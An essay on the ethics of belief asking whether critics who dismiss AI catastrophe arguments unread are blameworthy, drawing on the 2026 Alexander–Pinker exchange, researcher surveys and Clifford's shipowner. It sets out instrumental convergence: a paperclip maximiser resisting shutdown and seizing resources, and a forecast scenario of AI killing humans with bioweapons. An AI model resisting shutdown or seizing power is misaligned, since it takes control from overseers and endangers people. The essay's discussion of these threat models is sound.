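# Is it blameworthy to dismiss AI risk arguments without engaging with them?

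## The charge, the reply and what counts as engaging

An AI risk argument is an argument that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a comparable, irreversible catastrophe. Proponents of these arguments often complain that critics, meaning people who reject the arguments or deny that they deserve attention, do so without reading them. Critics tend to reply that there are many alarming claims, that their time is limited, and that it is reasonable to ignore most such claims. This dispute is largely separate from how big the risk is, because a critic's view could be right or wrong however carefully they reached it.

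The question belongs to the ethics of belief, the study of when people deserve praise or blame for what they believe and for how they came to believe it. Epistemic blame is for a failure in forming or maintaining beliefs, and moral blame is for a wrong. A man who skims his own contract and misjudges it deserves some epistemic blame, while a lawyer who does the same with a client's contract probably deserves both kinds.

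### The exchange of autumn 2026

On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI risk. Pinker had been publicly sceptical of AI doomsday scenarios since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should now defend his position against someone who would push back.

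Six days later Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, published in the magazine Quillette. He wrote that formal debates with an audience vote are "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", because they reduce a complex issue to two sides, reward zingers and depend on who turns up. He then gave four arguments in writing. Alexander answered on his blog. He conceded that in-person debates are bad for truth-seeking, but said that truth-seeking had not been the point. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable and wanted to see him account for it on a stage. Pinker (2026) replied at much greater length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, and four days later he argued his case again as a podcast guest in Shermer (2026), *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*.

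Alexander and Pinker disagree less than their tone suggests. Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls most doomsday scenarios preposterous, but he does not think AI is safe. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the September letter, he admits that he underestimated language models, and he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously. In Robbins's (2026) satire, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, both men agree that the technology is dangerous and needs regulation but not a ban.

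### Five things that "declining to engage" can mean

The phrase "decline to engage" is too broad to be much use because it covers at least five different acts. Pinker, for example, declined a debate but wrote two essays.

- Not reading the argument. Pinker had already traded emails about the future of language models with Alexander and others by June 2022, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*. Under a copy of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, a commenter still thought it possible that Pinker "simply hasn't read about" some of the field's central ideas.

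- Reading only a summary. Proponents do this too. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who posted *Critique of existential threats chapter in Enlightenment Now* recommended it while admitting to not having read Pinker's book. Whether a summary is enough depends on the summary. Five accurate sentences may let a reader find the weak premise, and the plot of a film will not.

- Reading without replying. From outside, this looks exactly like not reading. A professor who has worked through a book on AI catastrophe, found a hole in it and gone back to her own research has examined the argument, though nobody else can tell.

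- Replying in writing but refusing a debate. This is Pinker's position in September 2026, and it still struck some people as a default on something owed: one segment of Shapira, in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, bears the title "Does Pinker Owe Us a Debate?" It is hard to see why he would. Written argument lets each side quote the other and check the facts, and Alexander himself agrees that the stage is worse for finding out what is true.

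- Dismissing the argument in public. This can go with any of the other four. A person may read everything and then jeer, or read nothing and stay politely silent. Much of Alexander's grievance is about jeering. Pinker's defence is that he attacked an idea and never called Alexander names.

Only the first act, and sometimes the second, is a failure to examine the argument. Engaging here means examining an argument well enough to state its premises and say which one fails or holds. This is a fairly low standard, and a person can meet it in private.

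### Ignoring, suspending and rejecting

Ignoring a claim, suspending judgment on it and rejecting it each need a different kind of support. To ignore a claim is to give it no attention, which requires only having something better to do with the time. To suspend judgment is to have no settled view, which makes sense when the evidence a person has does not settle the matter. To reject a claim is to hold that it is false, which requires some reason to think so. Lack of time can justify not reading an argument, but it is not evidence that the argument is wrong, so a critic who calls a claim nonsense only for that reason has no support for that belief.

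Real critics are seldom easy to classify as rejecting the arguments or suspending judgment on them. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur and author, said in Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, that he could not categorically exclude extinction by AI, but that he ranked it with the chance that "aliens might land tomorrow". That is closer to rejecting, because Kaplan has a settled view that the probability is too low to worry about. Someone who suspends judgment would not be willing to say how low it is.

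It also matters which claim the critic rejects. The title of Marcus (2026), *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, denies only a prediction about 2030, and a person can agree with it while thinking a catastrophe in 2060 quite possible. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, does go further and writes of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", though he accepts that AI carries many real risks. Proponents also make different claims. Alexander's estimate of one in five is a much weaker claim than the book title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

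### The AI risk argument in brief

Versions differ, but most of them share a core that fits into five sentences:

1. Developers will probably build AI systems that are better than people at most of what gives people control over the world, such as research, planning, persuasion and engineering.
2. Nobody has a reliable way to give such systems exactly the goals that their makers intend, so some of them will pursue other goals.
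3. Agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation, because those means help with almost any goal.
4. A system that seeks those means, and is better than people at getting them, would take them at people's expense, and people could not stop it or undo the result.
5. So advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable, irreversible catastrophe.

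The third sentence is the thesis of instrumental convergence. Proponents usually explain it with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine resists being switched off because it can't make paperclips when it is off, and it seeks metal, energy and land because more of each means more paperclips. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* gives lay readers the conclusion proponents draw, that a machine could kill everyone without malice.

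A scenario is different from an argument. "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in 2025, has one ending in which an AI decides the surviving humans are too much of an impediment and kills them with biological weapons and a chemical trigger. Every detail added to a story makes the whole story less likely, so a critic can reasonably find this one far-fetched without saying which of sentences 1 to 4 is false.

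The first of Pinker's four arguments, as Alexander quotes it, disputes sentence 1. Pinker holds that intelligence is not a single quantity that rises from animals through people to superintelligence. He says any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it has to learn about the world through observation and experiment. Alexander replies that he needs only the ordinary sense of the word, in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He adds that later models will be more intelligent still, and that no one has a good argument for a ceiling just below the human level. He cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one general factor accounts for about 80% of the variance in AI models' benchmark scores. That finding counts against the first half of Pinker's objection but does little against the second, because a model can score well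 across every benchmark and still have to wait for the results of an experiment. Whichever of them is right, both are arguing about an identifiable premise, so Pinker's first argument counts as engaging.

His other well-known objection is weaker. He has long said that doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, and one of the 2022 commenters quoted his phrase about an "alpha-male lust for domination" as proof that he had not understood the other side. The commenter had a point, because sentence 3 does not mention a lust for anything. The paperclip machine seeks power only as a means. The objection that real systems do not pursue one goal at any cost would address sentence 3, and according to IT之家's report, the paperclip story assumes a system that does.

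### The charge as an argument

With these distinctions in place, the proponents' complaint can take a form precise enough to test:

1. The critic rejects the conclusion of the AI risk argument.
2. The critic has not examined the main arguments for it.
3. Someone so placed ought to examine them before rejecting the conclusion.
4. The critic has no excuse for not having done so.

So the critic is blameworthy.

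If one grants that a person who fails, without excuse, to do what he ought to do is to blame for the failure, it follows that the critic is to blame for dismissing AI risk arguments without engaging with them. He is to blame for rejecting their conclusion without examining it, not for being wrong. He would therefore still be to blame if AI turned out to be harmless, just as a drunk driver is still to blame if he arrives safely.

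Many people are not open to the charge, because Premise 1 is false of anyone who merely ignores the subject or has no settled view.

Premise 2 is a factual claim about particular people, and surveys can provide some evidence of how often it holds. It looks false of Pinker as stated. He can still be accused, more narrowly, of misstating one of the main arguments while examining others. *Critique of existential threats chapter in Enlightenment Now* made much the same complaint, that Pinker argued against positions nobody serious holds and skipped the strongest ones. Showing that he engaged badly requires different evidence from showing that he didn't engage at all.

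People also disagree about what "the main arguments" are. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, which is hostile to the doomsday case, points to two books, *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. But *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), written for the AI company Mechanize, complains that "there is no standard argument to respond to". The complaint is fair, because a critic who answers one book may be told that the real argument is in another. Still, a critic can answer the best version of the argument in two or three leading texts, and Premise 2 should require no more than that.

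Premise 4 allows an exception for someone who met only a garbled version of the argument or had every reason to trust a bad summary. The argument depends most on premise 3, which is also the premise most critics would deny if shown the list.

### The reply from limited attention

The reply is, roughly, that premise 3 is false because there are far more alarming claims than anyone could examine, and most come to nothing. A sensible person therefore judges them quickly and looks into only the few that seem likely or personally relevant. If AI catastrophe seems about as likely to someone as an alien landing, they don't have to read a book about it before dismissing it.

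A shortage of time is a strong defence for ignoring an argument, because considering arguments takes time. But premise 3 does not forbid ignoring. It concerns what a person should do *before rejecting* a claim. A shortage of time is not evidence that a claim is false, so the critic needs a further reason to defend rejecting it.

One candidate is evidentialism, the view that a belief is justified just when it fits the evidence the person has at the time. How much evidence the person gathered, and how carefully, makes no difference. If the little a critic knows about AI supports the belief that there will be no catastrophe, that belief is justified, even if the critic has left relevant books unread. An evidentialist can add that the critic ought to have read them, but only as a matter of ethics or prudence. The alternative view is that there are norms of inquiry, standards for which questions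 to pursue, how much evidence to gather and when to stop, and that breaking them is an intellectual failing in its own right. Even under evidentialism, though, a critic who knows little may not be justified in firmly believing there will be no catastrophe, because thin evidence often supports only suspending judgment.

The other candidate is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable one's own or other people's reasoning is, rather than about the subject itself. A teacher who knows that a pupil gets most long divisions wrong can doubt the next answer without checking it. Pinker argues this way in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He faults people who worry about AI for a bad habit of starting with a few assumptions and building a chain of abstract reasoning on them, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". The blog's Tyler Cowen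 called this harsh but said his own view was not far from it. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Chilson (2026) similarly complains that Yudkowsky and Soares make an extraordinary claim and offer a "daisy chain" instead of the extraordinary evidence it requires.

The length of the chain is a good reason for caution, but a critic cannot tell from length alone how likely catastrophe is. Suppose the critic gives each of sentences 1 to 4 a probability of one half, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance that all four hold is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. At one in five for each it is 0.16%, and at three in four it is about 32%, close to the top of Alexander's range. (Each figure is a floor, since catastrophe might also come by some other route.) To decide whether the answer is a fraction of one per cent or nearly a third, the critic has to examine the individual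 steps, which means engaging with the argument. Pinker would distrust all of these numbers; Robbins quotes him as calling such estimates "moods with decimal points". But if the numbers mean nothing, the critic cannot use them to support a confident "no" either.

There is also higher-order evidence against dismissing the argument. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without a company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. A critic may discount such testimony, as Prospect's article does with warnings from inside the industry, objecting to the assumption that the people who build a technology must know best. That objection applies less to academics, though they too may be poor judges of a question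 so far from their daily work. Either way, a critic who rejects the argument because its proponents reason badly is relying on a judgment about who is reliable. The survey is relevant to that judgment, and the critic can take it into account without reading Bostrom.

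## What surveys show about who knows the arguments

Premise 2 of the charge is that the critic has not examined the main arguments for AI catastrophe. Surveys can't show whether this is true of a particular person, but they can suggest how often it is true of a group. AI researchers are the best-studied group, and they matter here because critics often cite their lack of concern as a reason not to worry. That reason is much stronger if the unconcerned researchers have looked at the arguments.

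Most people who survey AI researchers ask what they believe, not what they have read. For the survey by Grace and colleagues that Alexander cites, the surveyors wrote to 19,874 addresses in late 2024, got 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, up from 5% a year earlier, and about a quarter gave at least 25%. But a researcher could answer "0%" whether or not they had read anything on the subject. An October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), has the same problem. About 30% of them found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years,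 but nobody knows how many of the others had seen the case for it.

### Field's survey of 111 experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked people directly about their knowledge. ("P(doom)" is slang for an estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The rest included about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship where Field was working. Of those emailed, 111 responded and 87 reached the final part of the survey. About two thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

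Respondents rated how well they knew eight terms on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Four came from AI safety. The alignment problem is how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors. Instrumental convergence is the idea that the paperclip maximiser illustrates. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

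| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it fairly well or well |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Among academics, 70% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, a high share given that most versions of the AI risk argument depend on this thesis. But 41% of the experts knew equally little about Markov random fields, a specialised topic in machine learning, so some of this is because specialists often don't know about other specialities.

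Field's abstract understates how many experts had heard of instrumental convergence. It says 21% "had heard of" it, but 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or well. The 63% combines people who had never heard the term with people who had heard it but knew nothing more. So at least 37% had heard of it, and the true figure is probably a good deal higher.

For premise 2, the 63% is the more relevant number, since someone who has only heard a term presumably can't explain it. But a researcher might know the argument without knowing the term, for example by having learned about the paperclip maximiser without coming across the phrase "instrumental convergence". 51% of Field's respondents agreed that self-preservation and control drives will "spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% of the sample accepted something close to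 the thesis while barely knowing its name. A person can also know the name well and still be unable to say which step of the argument is weakest.

### What researchers say when they hear the argument

A better test is to state the argument and ask what is wrong with it. Vael Gates did this in interviews with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 at random from submissions to two leading machine learning conferences and found the other five through recommendations. Gates didn't mention AI safety in the invitation emails, which should have reduced the number of people who agreed because they already cared about it.

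*Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that 76% of the interviewees had heard of AI safety in some capacity, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Field's figures suggest that the term "AI alignment" had spread by 2025, though the samples and questions differ.

Gates then put two arguments to the interviewees in ordinary language. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off or limiting them. These are close to the second and third sentences of the core argument. The interviewees were fairly evenly split on both.

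Some of those who disagreed thought developers would solve alignment in the normal course of their work, or would catch problems in testing before release. Others said nobody would design an objective that led to such behaviour, or that people or other AI systems would be watching. A few pointed out that humans are badly aligned with one another too, which might limit how much worse AI could be. Proponents have answers to all of these objections, and a first reaction is not a considered view. Still, each is an objection to an identifiable premise, which is most of what engaging requires. Premise 2 may therefore be true of many researchers but fairly easy to make false, at least if someone states the argument to them as briefly as Gates did.

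### Are people who know more also more worried?

Proponents sometimes suspect that critics are unworried because they don't know the arguments. Field found some support for this. Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that people overstate the catastrophic risks (a correlation of −0.23). Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

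Other surveys point the same way. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the 2023 round of the survey series that Alexander cites. Researchers who had thought a lot about whether AI would cause human extinction gave a median chance of 9%, and those who had thought little about it gave 5%. Hirabayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, found that students who had taken a computer science class in AI were more likely to want extinction risk treated as a global priority. (This last result is only loosely relevant, because a class in AI need not cover the arguments for catastrophe at all.)

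Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. This is much too strong for the data, partly because the correlation is weak. Its square is about 0.05, so differences in familiarity with the term account for roughly 5% of the variation in how overstated people think the risks are.

Secondly, the causation could run the other way. People who are unconcerned about AI have little reason to look up instrumental convergence. Knowledge of astrological terms probably goes with belief in astrology too, but that doesn't mean learning the terms would persuade sceptics.

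The safety researchers in the sample could also create a correlation by themselves. Most came from Field's own fellowship, and as a group they were both very familiar with the terms and very concerned. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 1.57 for agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27. If they scored about 2.5 points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, which seems plausible, a rough calculation gives a correlation of around −0.2 even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the other 90% of respondents. Field gives no figure for the sample without them, so it is hard to know whether there is any link among ordinary AI researchers.

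The 2023 survey avoids that last problem because its surveyors did not recruit from a safety fellowship. Causation could still run either way, since worrying about a subject leads people to think about it at least as reliably as the reverse.

### Whether reading changes minds

To separate these explanations, researchers have to give people the arguments and see whether their views change. Field tried this on a small scale, randomly assigning each respondent one of four short passages. Three were warnings: an excerpt on alignment by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; an essay by Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies; and part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario of the near future. The fourth, a *WIRED* article about AI that did not mention catastrophe, served as a comparison. Respondents rated nine statements about AI before and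 after reading.

The 87 readers became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. One reader complained that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Reading may still have an effect, because each of the four passages had only about 22 readers, and only a large effect would have shown up clearly. The passages also took less than five minutes to read, and skimming something that short, such as two pages of Russell, is not enough to examine the main arguments.

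A longer exposure had a larger effect in Kestin and Soares (2026), *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. In March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience had another 13 minutes. Of about 180 people present, 89 estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies went largely unimpeded, both before and after the event. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, although 61% gave the same answer both times.

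People who had heard less about the arguments before the event were more likely to raise their estimate. Of the 15 who had heard a little, 60% raised it and none lowered it. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised it. None of the ten self-described experts raised it and two lowered it, though two people are far too few to show a trend. Before the event, people who had heard more about the arguments were not noticeably more worried than people who had heard less. This is only weak evidence against Field's explanation of scepticism, because few unworried people attend a talk with that title.

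The study has obvious weaknesses, several of which Kestin and Soares admit. The speaker was one of the two people who ran the survey, there was no comparison group, and attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with what they had just heard. More importantly, an eloquent speaker can also move newcomers towards a false conclusion. The study is decent evidence that hearing the arguments changes some people's minds, but very little evidence about whether the arguments justify that change.

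Gates's interviews had a more durable effect. When Gates contacted the researchers again five or six months later, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work because of the interview. However, "a lasting effect" is vague and doesn't necessarily mean more worry. During the interviews, 24 of 58 interviewees said they had changed their mind about something, but Shermohammed and Gates warn about bias in this figure, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their mind.

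### When both sides know the arguments

The best evidence that critics and proponents would not converge, even with enough time and goodwill, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI catastrophe and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records at predicting world events. The other two sceptics and all 11 concerned participants were experts in relevant fields. For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, they read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent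 31.

At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, these figures were 0.12% and 20%, so the concerned group's estimate was still about 170 times the sceptics'. Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys, so ignorance of the arguments does not explain the gap that remained. The groups also agreed about a lot. Both thought that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity very severe harm within the next thousand years, and the concerned gave 40%. But the concerned expected AI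 to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, much as Pinker does, and said that demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would persuade them more.

The institute picked these 22 people because they already disagreed strongly, so they were not typical critics and proponents. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, referred many of the concerned experts. People with firm views may be the hardest to persuade, but the same pattern appeared in a larger study. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters had incentives to share their best arguments about several threats to humanity. After four months of discussion, neither side had materially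 changed the other's views.

This may be somewhat worse than usual. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, which covers adversarial collaborations across the sciences, about 34% of the scholars reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. Few had abandoned their original theory, though many ended up with a more nuanced one. The comparison is rough, because a scholar can report a shift in belief without having changed any numerical estimate.

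The collaboration matters to the charge of culpable dismissal mainly as a counterexample. The sceptics spent two working weeks on the question and could state the other side's case, but still put the risk at about one in a thousand. Premise 2 is plainly false of them, so proponents can't infer from someone's low estimate that they haven't read the arguments.

It is less clear what a busy critic should conclude. The value of reading the arguments depends partly on how likely they are to change the reader's mind, which seems considerably more likely for a newcomer than for someone who already knows both sides. So "I would only end up where I started" is a weak excuse for people who have never read the arguments. The charge of blameworthy dismissal also does not require that reading them would have changed the critic's mind.

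### Researchers who set the arguments aside

Surveys provide little evidence about why people neglect an argument, so the testimony of researchers who changed their minds is useful. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, gives the fullest account. He had known the arguments for years. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls that he read and evaluated a preprint of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood its arguments "intellectually", but went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe.

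Bengio had reasons at the time for putting off the argument for catastrophe. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He expected great social benefits long before any danger, and it seemed difficult to design safety mechanisms for systems that nobody yet knew how to build. None of these reasons shows that the argument is unsound, and Bengio now thinks he was wrong to put it off.

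ChatGPT gradually changed his mind. At first he looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured, and GPT-4 impressed him further. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He then started reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. In his case, he became worried before he did most of the reading, which is the reverse of what we would expect from Field's explanation.

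Bengio also offers a less flattering explanation. Accepting the argument meant asking whether his life's work might be harmful, and he thinks people tend to brush such thoughts aside or look for reassurance. If so, his neglect was partly motivated ignorance, which many philosophers would blame more harshly than a real lack of time. But it is hard to tell how much weight to give this explanation, because his old view that human-level AI was far off was common among researchers with much less to lose, and people who have changed their minds are not always good judges of why they held the earlier view.

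The AI researcher David Krueger writes in *Facing AI extinction* that before 2012 he knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but assumed that researchers must have good reasons not to worry about it. This was a sensible use of higher-order evidence. Ten years in the field convinced him that the main reasons for their lack of worry were cultural and historical. After several rounds of hype came to nothing, most researchers stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded, and were quick to dismiss outsiders' worries as science fiction. In his experience, AI researchers are "often ignorant" of the arguments.

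If Krueger is right, a lay critic who relies on AI researchers' lack of concern may be relying on people who have never looked into the arguments. This would also weaken the statistic that proponents like to cite, because a median estimate of 10% from 1,580 researchers is less impressive if most of them could not explain instrumental convergence.

Bengio and Krueger both came to agree with the proponents, and researchers who read Russell and stayed calm have much less reason to write about the experience. Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, puts the risk at effectively zero, according to Field. He has debated it many times with Bengio, so he has certainly heard the arguments. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio makes a different complaint about those who tell him not to worry. Without naming anyone, he says many of them feel certain that there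 is no danger but offer "no convincing chain of reasoning".

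## Whether there is a duty to seek evidence

Premise 3 of the charge is that critics ought to examine the main arguments before rejecting their conclusion. The best-known case for such a duty is a story the English mathematician W. K. Clifford told in 1877. A shipowner is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows it is old and has often needed repairs, and he doubts it is safe, but an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that it has come home from many voyages and that Providence will look after the families on board, until he sincerely believes the ship is sound. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford thought that the owner was guilty of the deaths, and that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived.

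The owner is at fault both for believing the ship is sound when his evidence suggests otherwise and for failing to have it inspected. Either fault could occur without the other. An owner with a recent certificate from an honest surveyor has good evidence that his ship is sound, but may still owe his passengers an inspection before they sail. Another owner might inspect the hull thoroughly, find rot, and talk himself into believing the rot is harmless.

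Clifford's principle, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". A person can obey this without seeking any evidence, by suspending judgment. If the shipowner in Clifford's story had stayed unsure whether his ship was safe and sent it out anyway, he would have obeyed the principle and behaved just as badly. The story does support a duty to inspect the ship, but the obvious explanation is moral, since he is responsible for his passengers' lives. It doesn't show that people have a duty to investigate merely because they hold an opinion.

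The American philosopher William James replied to Clifford in 1896 that we should aim to believe truths as well as to avoid errors, and that a person who never risks a mistake will miss many truths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief*, James and many of his followers held that people are sometimes permitted, and sometimes even obliged, to believe without sufficient evidence. This permission is of little use to a critic who hasn't read the AI risk argument, because James meant it for choices that evidence cannot settle, and nobody can know that a question is of that kind before looking at the evidence. If the permission did cover the critic, it would also cover a proponent who believes in catastrophe on thin evidence.

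James's two aims do show a drawback to dismissing alarming claims, since a critic who mainly fears being fooled will dismiss a lot of nonsense and occasionally something true. But missing a truth need not be blameworthy. *Epistemic and Moral Obligation Regarding Believing* (1998), a doctoral dissertation, treats James's aims as an objective duty, meaning what a person really ought to do. It contrasts this with subjective duty, which is what a person would be to blame for not doing.

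### An unread report

An example makes the rival views easier to compare. Ruth, a retired chemist, has read several articles by computer scientists who think AI catastrophe is a fantasy. Nothing else she knows about AI counts against their view, so she rejects the AI risk argument. A friend then mentions a free sixty-page online report that sets out the argument. Specialists whose judgment Ruth would normally trust take the report seriously, though not all of them agree with it. Ruth doesn't open it and still rejects the argument. If she has done something wrong, the fault could be in her belief, her inquiry, or both.

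### The evidentialist answer

Evidentialists judge Ruth's belief by the evidence she has now. In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) apply this standard to belief, disbelief and suspended judgment, and they accept the consequence that "justified beliefs can result from epistemically irresponsible actions".

Feldman and Conee are stricter about a case much like Ruth's. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith imagined a headstrong young physicist who presents a paper and is so taken with his own success that he fails to hear a senior colleague's devastating objection. Kornblith thought that the physicist's belief in his theory was no longer justified, and that evidentialists couldn't explain why. Feldman and Conee answer that whether the belief is justified depends on what the physicist notices. If he has no idea that anyone is objecting, his evidence has not changed and his belief is as justified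 as before. He may be unpleasant and lack intellectual integrity, but those are facts about his character. But if he knows that a senior colleague is objecting, that is evidence against his theory, even if he never learns what the objection is.

Ruth has noticed the objection, and her evidence already includes the fact that the report exists and that people she trusts take it seriously. She can still be justified in rejecting the argument, but only if the articles she has read outweigh that evidence. If they don't, she should suspend judgment, which she can do without opening the report.

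Some simple probability shows how much difference this can make. Suppose Ruth puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%. Asked about the report, she admits there is a one in ten chance that its arguments are good, and that if they are, she would end up at 20% after reading it. Her estimate now should equal the average of the estimates she expects to have after reading, weighted by how likely each one is. Even if her estimate would fall to zero in the other nine cases, the average is 0.1 × 20%, or 2%, which is twenty times the figure she gave. She has to raise her estimate or explain why the chance that the report is good is much lower than one in ten. (This assumes that good reasons would move her. If she expects only to be swept along by clever writing, she has no reason to adjust in advance.)

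Evidentialists treat not reading the report as a separate matter. Simion, in *Epistemic Oughts of Attention*, quotes Feldman's later view that decisions about finding new evidence are "prudential or moral matters, not strictly epistemic matters". Stapleford (2012), in *Epistemic Duties and Failure to Understand One's Evidence*, likewise thinks that our epistemic duty is to proportion our beliefs to the evidence we possess. An evidentialist could therefore still accept premise 3, but would read its "ought" as moral or practical. If Ruth's belief fits her evidence, proponents could not fault her belief and would have to show that she owed it to someone, perhaps herself, to find out more.

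A common complaint about evidentialism is that it rewards people for avoiding evidence. Ruth's belief, for example, would be more secure if her friend had never mentioned the report. But ignorance does change what it is reasonable to believe, and recognizing this doesn't mean praising ignorance. Someone who hasn't seen today's news can reasonably believe that a minister who resigned this morning is still in office. Deliberate avoidance is often different, even by evidentialist standards, because people who avoid a report they suspect would persuade them usually have some reason for the suspicion, and that reason is evidence they already have.

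Some philosophers think evidentialists are committed to duties of inquiry. In *Evidentialism and Epistemic Duties to Inquire*, McWilliams (2023) notes that evidence is often complex, so a person has to reflect to see what it supports. Sometimes this reflection is itself a way of gathering more evidence. If so, a duty to believe in line with complex evidence includes a duty to inquire. Ruth's evidence is fairly complex, because she has to weigh a few articles against the interest of some specialists. If McWilliams is right, she may well have a duty to think about this carefully, but it would take a further argument to show that she must read sixty pages she has never seen.

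### How much evidence a person must seek

At the other extreme, Richard Hall and Charles Johnson argued in 1998 that people have an epistemic duty to seek more evidence about anything they are not certain of. On their view, Ruth would have to read the report, and the fault would be in her inquiry. But no report on the future of AI will make her certain, so she would also have to read the replies to it, then the replies to those, and so on for the rest of her life.

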